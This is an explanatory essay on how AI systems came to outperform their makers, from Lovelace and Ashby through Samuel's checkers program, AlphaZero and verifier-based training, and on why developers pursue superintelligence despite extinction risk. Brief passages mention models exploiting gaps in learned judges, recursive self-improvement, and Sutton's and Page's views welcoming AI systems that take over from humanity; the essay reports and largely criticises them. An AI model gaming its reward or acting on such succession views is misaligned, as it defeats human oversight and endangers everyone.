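# Why humans keep building systems more capable than themselves

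## What it means for a machine to surpass its makers, and how it can happen

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, proving theorems or writing software. Machines already do some of these things better than the people who built them. Chess programs passed the best human players decades ago, and programs that work in ordinary language now outdo specialists at parts of mathematics and programming. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest existing capability, are working on stronger ones. Some openly aim to build superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

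Many of the builders also think that such a system could do enormous harm, and by December 2026 leading developers were asking for limits while they trained their next models. Their reasons for continuing involve curiosity, belief, money and competition, and people disagree about whether the pursuit has to end with humans losing control of what they have made. The first and more basic question is how anyone can make something that does the maker's own work better than the maker.

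### Capability, autonomy, control and alignment

Capability is how well a system achieves results on a task or range of tasks, regardless of its goals or authority. The capability gap is the difference in capability between a system and the people who made or oversee it. Capability is separate from autonomy, which is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving each step. Control is people's continuing ability to understand, direct, correct and stop a system in time for it to matter. Loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend.

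A tower crane far surpasses its makers at lifting, moving loads that no gang of labourers could. This troubles nobody, because the crane has almost no autonomy; an operator works the levers. Control over it is as reliable as the operator, the brakes and the emergency stop. Alignment is hardly an issue, since a crane has no goals.

A chess engine (a program that plays chess or a similar game) picks its own moves, so it has full autonomy within the game. It also has a goal in the thin sense that its calculations favour moves that lead to won positions, which is what its users want. The capability gap between the engine and its makers is enormous. But anyone can close the program at any moment, and nothing it does has any effect beyond the board.

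Suppose a company connects a language model to its own systems as an agent, so that the model can read email, change code and pay invoices. It may be worse at any one of these jobs than the employee who used to do it. Its autonomy depends on its permissions. It has little if a clerk has to approve every payment, and much more if the company drops that rule, although the model and its capability are the same. Control depends on whether the staff can tell what the agent is doing and can stop it before the money has gone, so a mediocre system with wide permissions may be harder to control than a brilliant one with none. A high score on an accounting test does not establish whether the agent is aligned.

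The chess engine is a narrow system, capable in only one domain. A general system is capable across many domains, and the usual example is a large language model that works as an agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines general-purpose AI by the wide variety of tasks it can perform in different contexts. Narrow superiority is easy to establish because there is one scale and a winner. General superiority is harder to establish because there is no such scale, and a system can be far ahead of its makers on one task and behind them on the next. It also matters which makers are meant, since hundreds of people may work on a single model. Beating all of them working together for a month is a much larger achievement than beating each of them at their own speciality.

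### Lovelace's objection

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing made the remark famous as an objection to thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he also discussed its usual interpretation, that a machine can do *only* what its maker tells it to do. If that is right, the maker's knowledge would seem to limit what the machine can do.

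A machine can surpass its makers in speed and accuracy while using a method they gave it. A pocket calculator does long division faster than its designer and without slips, even though the designer understands the method completely. It is harder to explain how a machine could surpass its makers when it would need a better method, or better judgement, than anyone could give it.

Turing thought the evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality, but that this did not show that no machine could have it. To the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, he answered that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had not worked out properly what they would do. He thought the claim rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone, the assumption that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. A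 person can write every line of a program and have no idea what follows from it. Turing did not expect this reply to silence his critic, who would attribute the surprise to a creative act by Turing himself. The reply is correct, but it is weaker than the next one, because a program can surprise its author by being bad.

Turing gave a better reply later in the same paper, where he proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, instead of writing a program for an adult mind. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. The experimenter would need to tell which of two attempts was better, but would not need to know how to write a good mind. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and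 the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who became a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), posed the question in a 1952 journal paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" Asaro (1999), in his *Bibliography* of Ashby's work, also lists a short talk, "Mechanical Chess Player", at the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics in March of that year. Ashby concluded that a machine could outplay its designer, provided that, as Roger Conant put it in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* (1981), his introduction to a reprint of the paper, the designer builds it to use information from its own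 experience. The machine can then show more design than the designer put in, because its true designer is that person together with the environment that keeps sending it results. Conant noticed that this bears on a famous argument for the existence of God, in which it is taken as self-evident that no made thing can contain more design than its maker gave it.

A mediocre chess player who wants to build a strong chess machine needs it to learn from experience, because any rules he writes for it will include his own mistakes. If he believes that a certain kind of sacrifice is always bad, his machine will never try one and so can never find the positions in which it wins. He does better to take candidate strategies from a source without his biases, even a random one, and keep those that win games. He can judge the results despite his limited skill because the rules of chess define who has won,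 and even a beginner can recognise checkmate.

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, put the argument in general terms. He wrote that a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can produce new ideas in any quantity. A genius has the rarer ability to throw the bad ones away, so intelligence, on this view, is selection. He then raised a critic's objection that somebody has to make the selecting device, so it can select only what its maker made it to select, and can do no more than its maker can.

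Ashby answered with an analogy to power. A stoker with a shovel can keep a whole factory running because his small effort releases a much larger source of energy, even though a medieval engineer could have proved that no machine gives out more work than the man driving it puts in. Selection can also work in two stages. Ashby imagined needing a plumber and choosing between the two he knew, which is a choice of one bit. That choice led his secretary to make a much larger one, finding the man's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits (the base-two logarithm of 50,000). In the same way, a designer can choose a test, and the machine can search through possibilities the designer never looked at.

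Ashby had built a device of this kind, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components, each acting on the others, and four needles that had to settle in the middle. Whenever they did not, the machine changed its own connections, using about 300,000 combinations that he had taken from a table of random numbers. He had not foreseen which combinations would bring the needles back. Ashby's remedy was to replace the table with a source of noise, because all this variety might otherwise seem to come from the designer who supplied the table.

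A harder objection is that the search would take too long. With ten men a side and six squares open to each, Ashby reckoned, a machine that tried a million combinations a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves. He accepted that trying everything was hopeless, but argued that real problems have structure that can shorten the search. Suppose a problem has a thousand parts, with a hundred options for each. Testing every combination would take unimaginably long, but if each part can be settled separately, there are only 100,000 tests to make, which at one a second takes a little over a day. Knowledge from earlier problems narrows the search further. It also helps if small changes in a solution make small changes in its quality, because the searcher can then tell which direction leads to improvement. Chess, he admitted, is bad in this respect, because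 moving a rook by one square can change everything. His argument shows that a designer's ability is no limit in principle, but whether anyone can find a better player in a reasonable time depends on how good the candidates are and how quickly they can be tested.

### A small example

Suppose a designer has a chess program that scores positions by a fixed rule, and she has run out of ideas for improving the rule. She has a computer change the rule at random, then plays the new version against the old one until 1,000 games have ended in a win for either side. The new version wins 550 of them.

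That result is unlikely to be luck. If the two rules were equally good, each game would be a coin toss, and the standard error of the winning share would be the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, about 1.6 percentage points. The observed 55% is more than three standard errors above 50%, and equal rules would produce such a lead less than once in a thousand matches of this length, so she keeps the new version. Over 100 games, 55% would have been very weak evidence, because equal rules do at least that well nearly one time in five. If she has tried a thousand useless alterations, one or so will probably pass the long test by luck, so a sensible designer tests the winner again on fresh games before she trusts it.

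One such step is a small gain, since a 55% winning share is worth only about 35 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. But the steps add up. If ten in a row are real improvements of this size and ratings behave as the Elo model assumes, the tenth version should beat the original in about 88 of every 100 decisive games. The designer can get this far by counting wins, without becoming a better player herself, and may by then have a program that she cannot beat, with a scoring rule that she could not have written and perhaps cannot explain.

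The example works because judging a result is often much easier than producing it. A person who could never write a proof may be able to check one line by line, and anyone can try a key in a lock. But some results are hard to judge. A person may have to wait twenty years to find out whether career advice was good, and may not know even then.

### From checkers to self-play

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, programmed a computer to learn checkers. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, with only eight to ten hours of machine time.

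The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring a feature of the board, such as how freely the two sides could move. Samuel supplied 38 terms, of which 16 were active at any time and the rest were held in reserve. He did not specify how much each one mattered, or even whether a high value was good or bad. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played. It compared its quick score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the quick score closer to the deeper one, on the reasoning that even a crude scoring rule does better when it looks further. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during the game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and three marks usually led to a drastic change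 in its scoring to get it out of a dead end. This is an early case of self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself.

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The program played extremely poorly at the start, but by the end observers called it a better-than-average player. Learning was erratic, partly because Beta could copy a bad set of weights after a single lucky win by Alpha. For a second series, Samuel let Beta copy the weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games, and Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. A programming error had disabled the copying for part of that run, so the two records are not strictly comparable. After 28 games the program played a good middle game but still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

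Much of this came from Samuel. He wrote the list of terms, and he admitted that he had been unable to define some of the ideas strong players seem to use. He also fixed one term by hand, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's task. If he had reversed its sign, the same learning procedure would have made the program just as skilled at losing its pieces, which is a clear example of how capability can be separate from alignment.

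By 1964 Samuel's checkers program was beating him regularly, Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in *Fortune*. In the article, Samuel played down the result, saying that the machine won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person could not know. He said that teaching a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine would have, so its maker would remain superior. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, drew a very different lesson about control from such learning programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article based on a lecture of December 1959. As late as 1967 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay the masters.

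Samuel's account of why machines win no longer fit the evidence fifty years later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from their rules alone. Earlier chess machines, including Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, scored positions using features that grandmasters had worked out. AlphaZero replaced those features with a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function whose settings started out random.

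Given a position, the network produces two things: a probability for each legal move, **p**, and a forecast *v* of the result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program uses both to steer a search through possible continuations. The search yields an improved set of move probabilities, **π**, and the program plays from these, for both sides, to the end of the game. The rules then give the true result *z*. Training changes the network's settings θ a little at a time so as to reduce

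(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first part shrinks as the forecast gets closer to what happened, and the second as the network's first guess gets closer to what the search preferred. The last part only keeps the settings from growing too large. The adjusted network then plays the next games with a better search, which gives it better targets. This is broadly Samuel's method of moving the quick judgement towards the deep one, but nobody has to supply a list of terms. The settings also vary smoothly, so the training method can work out which way to move each one. This makes the space of networks much easier to search than chess itself, which is as discontinuous as Ashby feared.

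AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, used a rule close to the one in the example above: a new player replaced the old one if it won 55% of their games. AlphaZero had no such test and instead updated a single network continually. Training on some 5,000 specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. At Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. These results apply only to games played at a minute a move on hardware that DeepMind chose, and chess engines have improved since.

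AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than computing a handcrafted score, so AlphaZero's smaller search does not mean it won with less computing. But it also did not fit Samuel's description of an infallible clerk. Silver and colleagues found that it had independently discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings, and it beat Stockfish from every one of them. Its makers supplied the rules, the learning procedure and a great deal of computing power, and it developed its judgement by playing games against itself.

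*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go.

### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Games suit this method well because the rules are exact, the winner is known, and a computer can play millions of games for the price of the electricity. Language models undergo the same kind of training, but a developer first trains them to predict a vast body of mostly human text. At this stage, larger models and more data bring fairly regular gains (the "scaling laws"). The resulting model can already produce plausible answers to most questions. The developer then trains it by reward, which is called reinforcement learning.

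*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing practice problems automatically, describes the common training procedure. The trainer gives the model a question and samples several answers. A checking program, called the verifier, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer then adjusts the model's settings to make answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. The verifier does not need to be able to solve the problem itself. It may compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the code written for a programming task against a set of tests.

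According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning with a verifier has become the dominant way to refine large reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made it central from 2024 onwards. The older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards answers that model scores highly. Because a verifier checks whether an answer is correct rather than whether people would prefer it, a model can keep improving past the point where its makers could have written the answer themselves.

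Ashby's difficulty about time remains. If none of the sampled answers is right, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* finds this problem especially severe in domains that are mostly new to the model. The long first stage of training on human text matters so much because it makes the sampled answers good enough that a few of them succeed, which is Ashby's point about knowledge from earlier problems. Lovelace's objection therefore still has a little force, because these systems begin from what people have written and people decide what counts as success.

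The method is also limited by how well results can be checked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be made so. For such work, developers fall back on a learned judge, an approximation whose gaps the model in training can exploit. Language models are therefore likely to surpass people first in mathematics and programming, and more slowly in work whose quality depends on context and opinion.

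### General systems in late 2026

The most striking recent AI result is in mathematics. El País, in *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, drawing on *Nature* and the Associated Press, reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The computer-checkable version ran to more than 17 million lines. Within about a week, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his checks, which found that several independent programs accepted the proof and that it proved the intended statement. Mathematicians were still reconstructing the reasoning in a form that people can use. In programming, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific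 coding tasks, in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program before hidden tests scored it. This is a short news item and thinner evidence than the proof. AI agents do less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them 240 real freelance commissions and compares what they deliver with the work that the client accepted. El País reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.25% of the commissions, nearly twice the 21.25% of Claude Opus 5.5 but still less than half. In February, Bengio and colleagues called AI capabilities "jagged", noting that leading systems still made mistakes in counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Some of those failures may since have been fixed, but AI capabilities remain uneven.

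The work of building AI is partly checkable, and models now do a fair share of it. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for October 2026. Without human intervention, agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They finished 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI reports that the agents are weak in research judgement and in planning experiments, and warns that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to fix. These are a developer's estimates of its own product's performance, and the share of tasks finished does not measure how much faster research progresses. They are still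 relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. By OpenAI's figures, its agents were some way from that full form in October, since they failed to finish about two-thirds of the longer tasks on their own, and the company still described people as central to the work.

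## Curiosity and the belief that such systems should exist

Companies now pay for most of the work on frontier models and compete to sell the results, but some people would have reasons to do this work even without profit or rivals. They may find the problem irresistible, expect enormous good from solving it, or believe that minds greater than ours ought to exist. One researcher can have all three motives. Strong evidence of danger should make someone who wants to save lives reconsider, but it may leave a curious person just as curious.

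### The pull of a solvable problem

Artificial intelligence took its name from a funding proposal. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They explained at length why the problems looked tractable, but wrote almost nothing about how the solutions would be used. Scientists usually write this way to foundations that fund science, so the proposal is only weak evidence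 of what they privately wanted.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave this motive its best-known name. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He was answering questions about the hydrogen bomb, though people usually quote the remark as being about the atomic bomb. He did add that it had been that way with the atomic bomb, although the wartime project was also motivated by fear of a German bomb. In October 1949, a committee he chaired had advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The design at the time was poor. By early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better one, and Oppenheimer told the hearing he doubted the committee would have written the same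 report if it had known about it.

In 1949 Oppenheimer objected to the hydrogen bomb on technical grounds, but he also signed a statement warning that it might become a weapon of genocide. A new design in 1951 resolved his technical objection without answering the moral one, and his opposition still faded. That change is better evidence for the appeal of a good solution than his later remark about "technically sweet" ideas alone. But he made the remark at his 1954 security hearing, while defending himself against the suspicion that he had obstructed the bomb out of disloyalty, and a purely technical reason for changing his mind suited him.

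In 2015, Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The New Yorker* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he did his research if he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too "sweet", using Oppenheimer's word. When Hinton left Google in 2023, *The New York Times* reported that he used to answer such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer but no longer did.

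Elon Musk made a similar admission in June 2025, when he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it (quoted in Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. The mathematician Olle Häggström pairs this with another of Oppenheimer's remarks, that people find deep things in science because it was possible to find them (Häggström (2025), *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Remarks like these are partly confessions, but they are also convenient, because if discovery simply happens, no particular person decided to make it.

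### Evidence beyond anecdote

A few famous men have described the appeal of the work, but there is much less evidence about what motivates the thousands of others who do it. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a survey of AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the most direct evidence. It asked about working on projects funded by the US Department of Defense, and respondents rated interesting research and the ability to do good as the most compelling reasons to do so. About 38% felt positive about such work, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. However, the survey covers one unusual kind of job, and people have some reason to mention creditable motives first when they explain why they would take a job.

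In a 2022 study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, published around 2008 and around 2018, and recorded the values those papers appealed to. Nearly all appealed to performance. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. This is consistent with researchers being absorbed in a problem, but authors also write what reviewers reward. The sample also predates 2020, when one of the two conferences began requiring statements about wider impact.

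The largest recent survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers attitudes. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. Of these researchers, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% believed AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% named a risk to human existence and another 4% named alignment and control, though those who gave other answers may also have worried about extinction. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited took part, most respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and they answered before the systems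 of 2025 and 2026 existed. Still, most AI researchers in 2024 did not seem to think they were building something terrible.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The other 23% chose the direct pursuit. Frontier developers need only some thousands of able people, though, and can recruit them from that minority. Many things can satisfy curiosity about intelligence, including a small program that learns words the way a child does, so curiosity alone cannot explain why anyone aims at superintelligence.

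### The cost of delay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he works on AI because of the benefits he expects from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would be the most effective way to speed up that work. He gains from being believed, since he runs a company that sells AI. But people who don't run such a company can have the same motive, and many who have lost a relative to a disease would understand it.

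It also leads to an argument for haste, which runs roughly as follows.

1. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.
2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted would prevent most of these deaths.
3. Nothing else will prevent them nearly as soon.
4. Each year of delay makes the launch of a superintelligence safer, but only by a limited amount.
5. The best choice is the one that gives people now alive the most years of life.

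People should therefore wait only while the safety they gain from another year outweighs the lives they lose in it.

Suppose a launch today had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and another year of safety work would cut this to 8%. About 62 million people would die during that year. Launching today would leave an average of 7.2 billion people alive. Launching next year would leave about 7.3 billion, or 92% of the 7.94 billion still living, so waiting would be better. If the year's work cut the risk only to 9.5%, the average would be 7.18 billion and waiting would be worse. The break-even point is a cut of about 0.7 percentage points.

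The fullest version of the argument comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He had spent much of his career warning about extinction, so the paper surprised many of his readers. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who will die fairly soon without it. In his simplest model people either launch superintelligence at once or never do. Without it they have 40 more years to live on average. With it, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

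(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. Most of the work in this sum is done by the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. His formula implies that people should launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to

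(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. A world that starts with a 20% risk should then wait eight months, and one that starts with 50% a little over nine years.

These results depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the population a year. At that rate, the threshold drops to about 6%, and even someone who accepts every premise should wait about eleven years instead of eight months in the world that starts with a 20% risk. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will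 rise as they age.

In Bostrom's models, the best delay is longer if people care less about distant years, or if they value an extra decade less when they already expect to live a thousand years. It is shorter if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer. He expects safety research to go fastest once a system of the relevant kind exists for researchers to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that his models do not on their own support any particular policy.

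The third premise is doubtful. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could get the medical advances from powerful tools that lack either the autonomy or the generality of a superintelligence. If he is right, delaying superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths than the argument supposes. Bostrom accepts the principle and calculates that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could justify a much longer wait, but he thinks such treatments are more plausible if AGI is several decades away. Amodei has a different objection. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems. In Bostrom's terms, people can choose to raise *r*, and they should ask how to do that before asking when to launch.

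The fifth premise leaves out everyone who is not yet born. If extinction would also prevent a vast number of future lives, then a small reduction in its probability can outweigh any number of deaths from delay, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. Barnett (2026) is not persuaded. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he supports faster development because he expects it to bring better medicine, greater prosperity and other benefits to billions of people alive today, and he remarks that people almost never demand calculations about the next billion years outside debates about AI. His complaint about consistency is fair, but it is a weaker defence here than elsewhere because few other decisions could plausibly end the species. People can also object to extinction because their grandchildren would never have children, without counting 10²³ possible descendants.

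An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The calculation that justifies a 97% chance of universal death would also justify the certain death of 97% of people, so long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Few people would find the second acceptable. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström adds that most people do not want what the model maximises. He thinks they would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a prospect of living to 1,000.

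### Whose permission a developer would need

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his earlier paper, Häggström imagined a taxi reaching a canal bridge just as it begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, but the driver at least asks. Häggström points out that Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking. Bostrom's heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, whereas building superintelligence is like operating on everyone, including those who have refused.

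Häggström sees that he cannot simply borrow informed consent from medicine. Giving every person a veto would block any project that affects many people, but without vetoes some people would bear a risk they had not agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he proposes a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum.

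A defender of speed can answer that delay also affects people who never agreed to it. A woman with a fatal illness did not vote for a ten-year pause, and Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Neither course has everyone's permission, but that does not entitle a company to choose between them on everyone's behalf. The consent objection would hold even if Bostrom's arithmetic were perfect, because it concerns who may take the gamble, not whether the odds are good.

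Voters would then have to decide how much risk is tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If each new model brought a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly below 50%.

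### The view that AI should succeed humanity

Some people do not regard machines replacing humans as a disaster. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to intelligent machines that would outgrow us and take over our future, and he urged readers to think of them as descendants. Parents do not usually resent children who surpass them. He reasoned that most of what people pass on is culture, not genes, and that machines could carry it further than any biological child.

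In a talk that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, imagines that AI systems refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone, and asks whether that would be so bad. Humans came after earlier forms of life, and he finds it arrogant to think that we should be the last. He has also argued that succession is inevitable because the most intelligent beings will sooner or later gain the most resources and power, though a person could believe this and still dread the outcome.

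Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view, though we know of it only from people who heard him. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an account of an argument between Page and Musk. According to that account, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. When Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, Page accused him of favouring humans over the digital life of the future. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also heard Page argue with Musk, describes him in *Life 3.0* (2017) as believing that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. That view is milder than welcoming extinction, and the evidence for the harsher version is poor because it comes from an adversary's memory of a quarrel.

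The best argument for succession starts from the claim that valuing a mind less because it runs on silicon is mere prejudice. One can accept this and still object to succession, because any value in a successor's life presumably depends on whether it has experiences, and perhaps on whether it cares about anything worth caring about. Greater capability guarantees neither. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sutton and Page wrongly assume that more intelligence brings more goodness. They too would consider it a tragedy if nobody ever built minds smarter than ours, but they disagree with the two men about what would happen if people built them now. Sutton also appeals to evolution, but the extinction of earlier species gives us no reason to help bring about our own. Even parents who are proud of their children do not usually agree to be killed by them, and many of the people who would die in Sutton's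 example never wanted such children.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that scientists and executives have openly supported human extinction in "a few cases". The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues provides little evidence of how common this view is, because respondents did not have to choose between humanity and a successor. The view seems rare, but its holders have had more influence than their number suggests, because Sutton's methods are widely used in modern AI and Page controlled one of the companies that developed it.

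### Why people build what they say they fear

Most of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed think AI will do more good than harm, so it isn't puzzling that they work on it. It is more puzzling that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all kept building AI after signing a public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction from it.

Self-interest is hard to separate from nobler motives because it often leads to the same behaviour. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an early model of the timing problem, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, because they lose only their own lives if it goes wrong and may die before a cautious project is finished. A rich man of sixty who wants to live for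 centuries and a doctor who wants to save her patients could therefore use the same figures to argue for haste. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as further private reasons for wanting AGI early.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that cynical explanations of this sort contain some truth but are exaggerated, and that habit explains more. They write that engineers generally design bridges so that the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000, while Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at between 10 and 25%. That is at least 10,000 times as high, yet people in the field discuss such numbers casually. Familiarity can make any risk look normal. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted a death rate of between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients because it was good by the standards of medicine. They later reduced it about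 a hundredfold with simple rules for monitoring.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite ordinary optimism, like that of a first-time builder who is sure the job will finish on schedule. They suspect that many executives do not believe their own warnings in the way people believe in an immediate danger. Altman once remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Yudkowsky and Soares find in this none of the grief or horror that such a prediction should produce. They also point to selection. In their account, OpenAI was founded by people who had persuaded themselves that it would be all right, and by none of those who thought in 2015 that the problem might be truly difficult.

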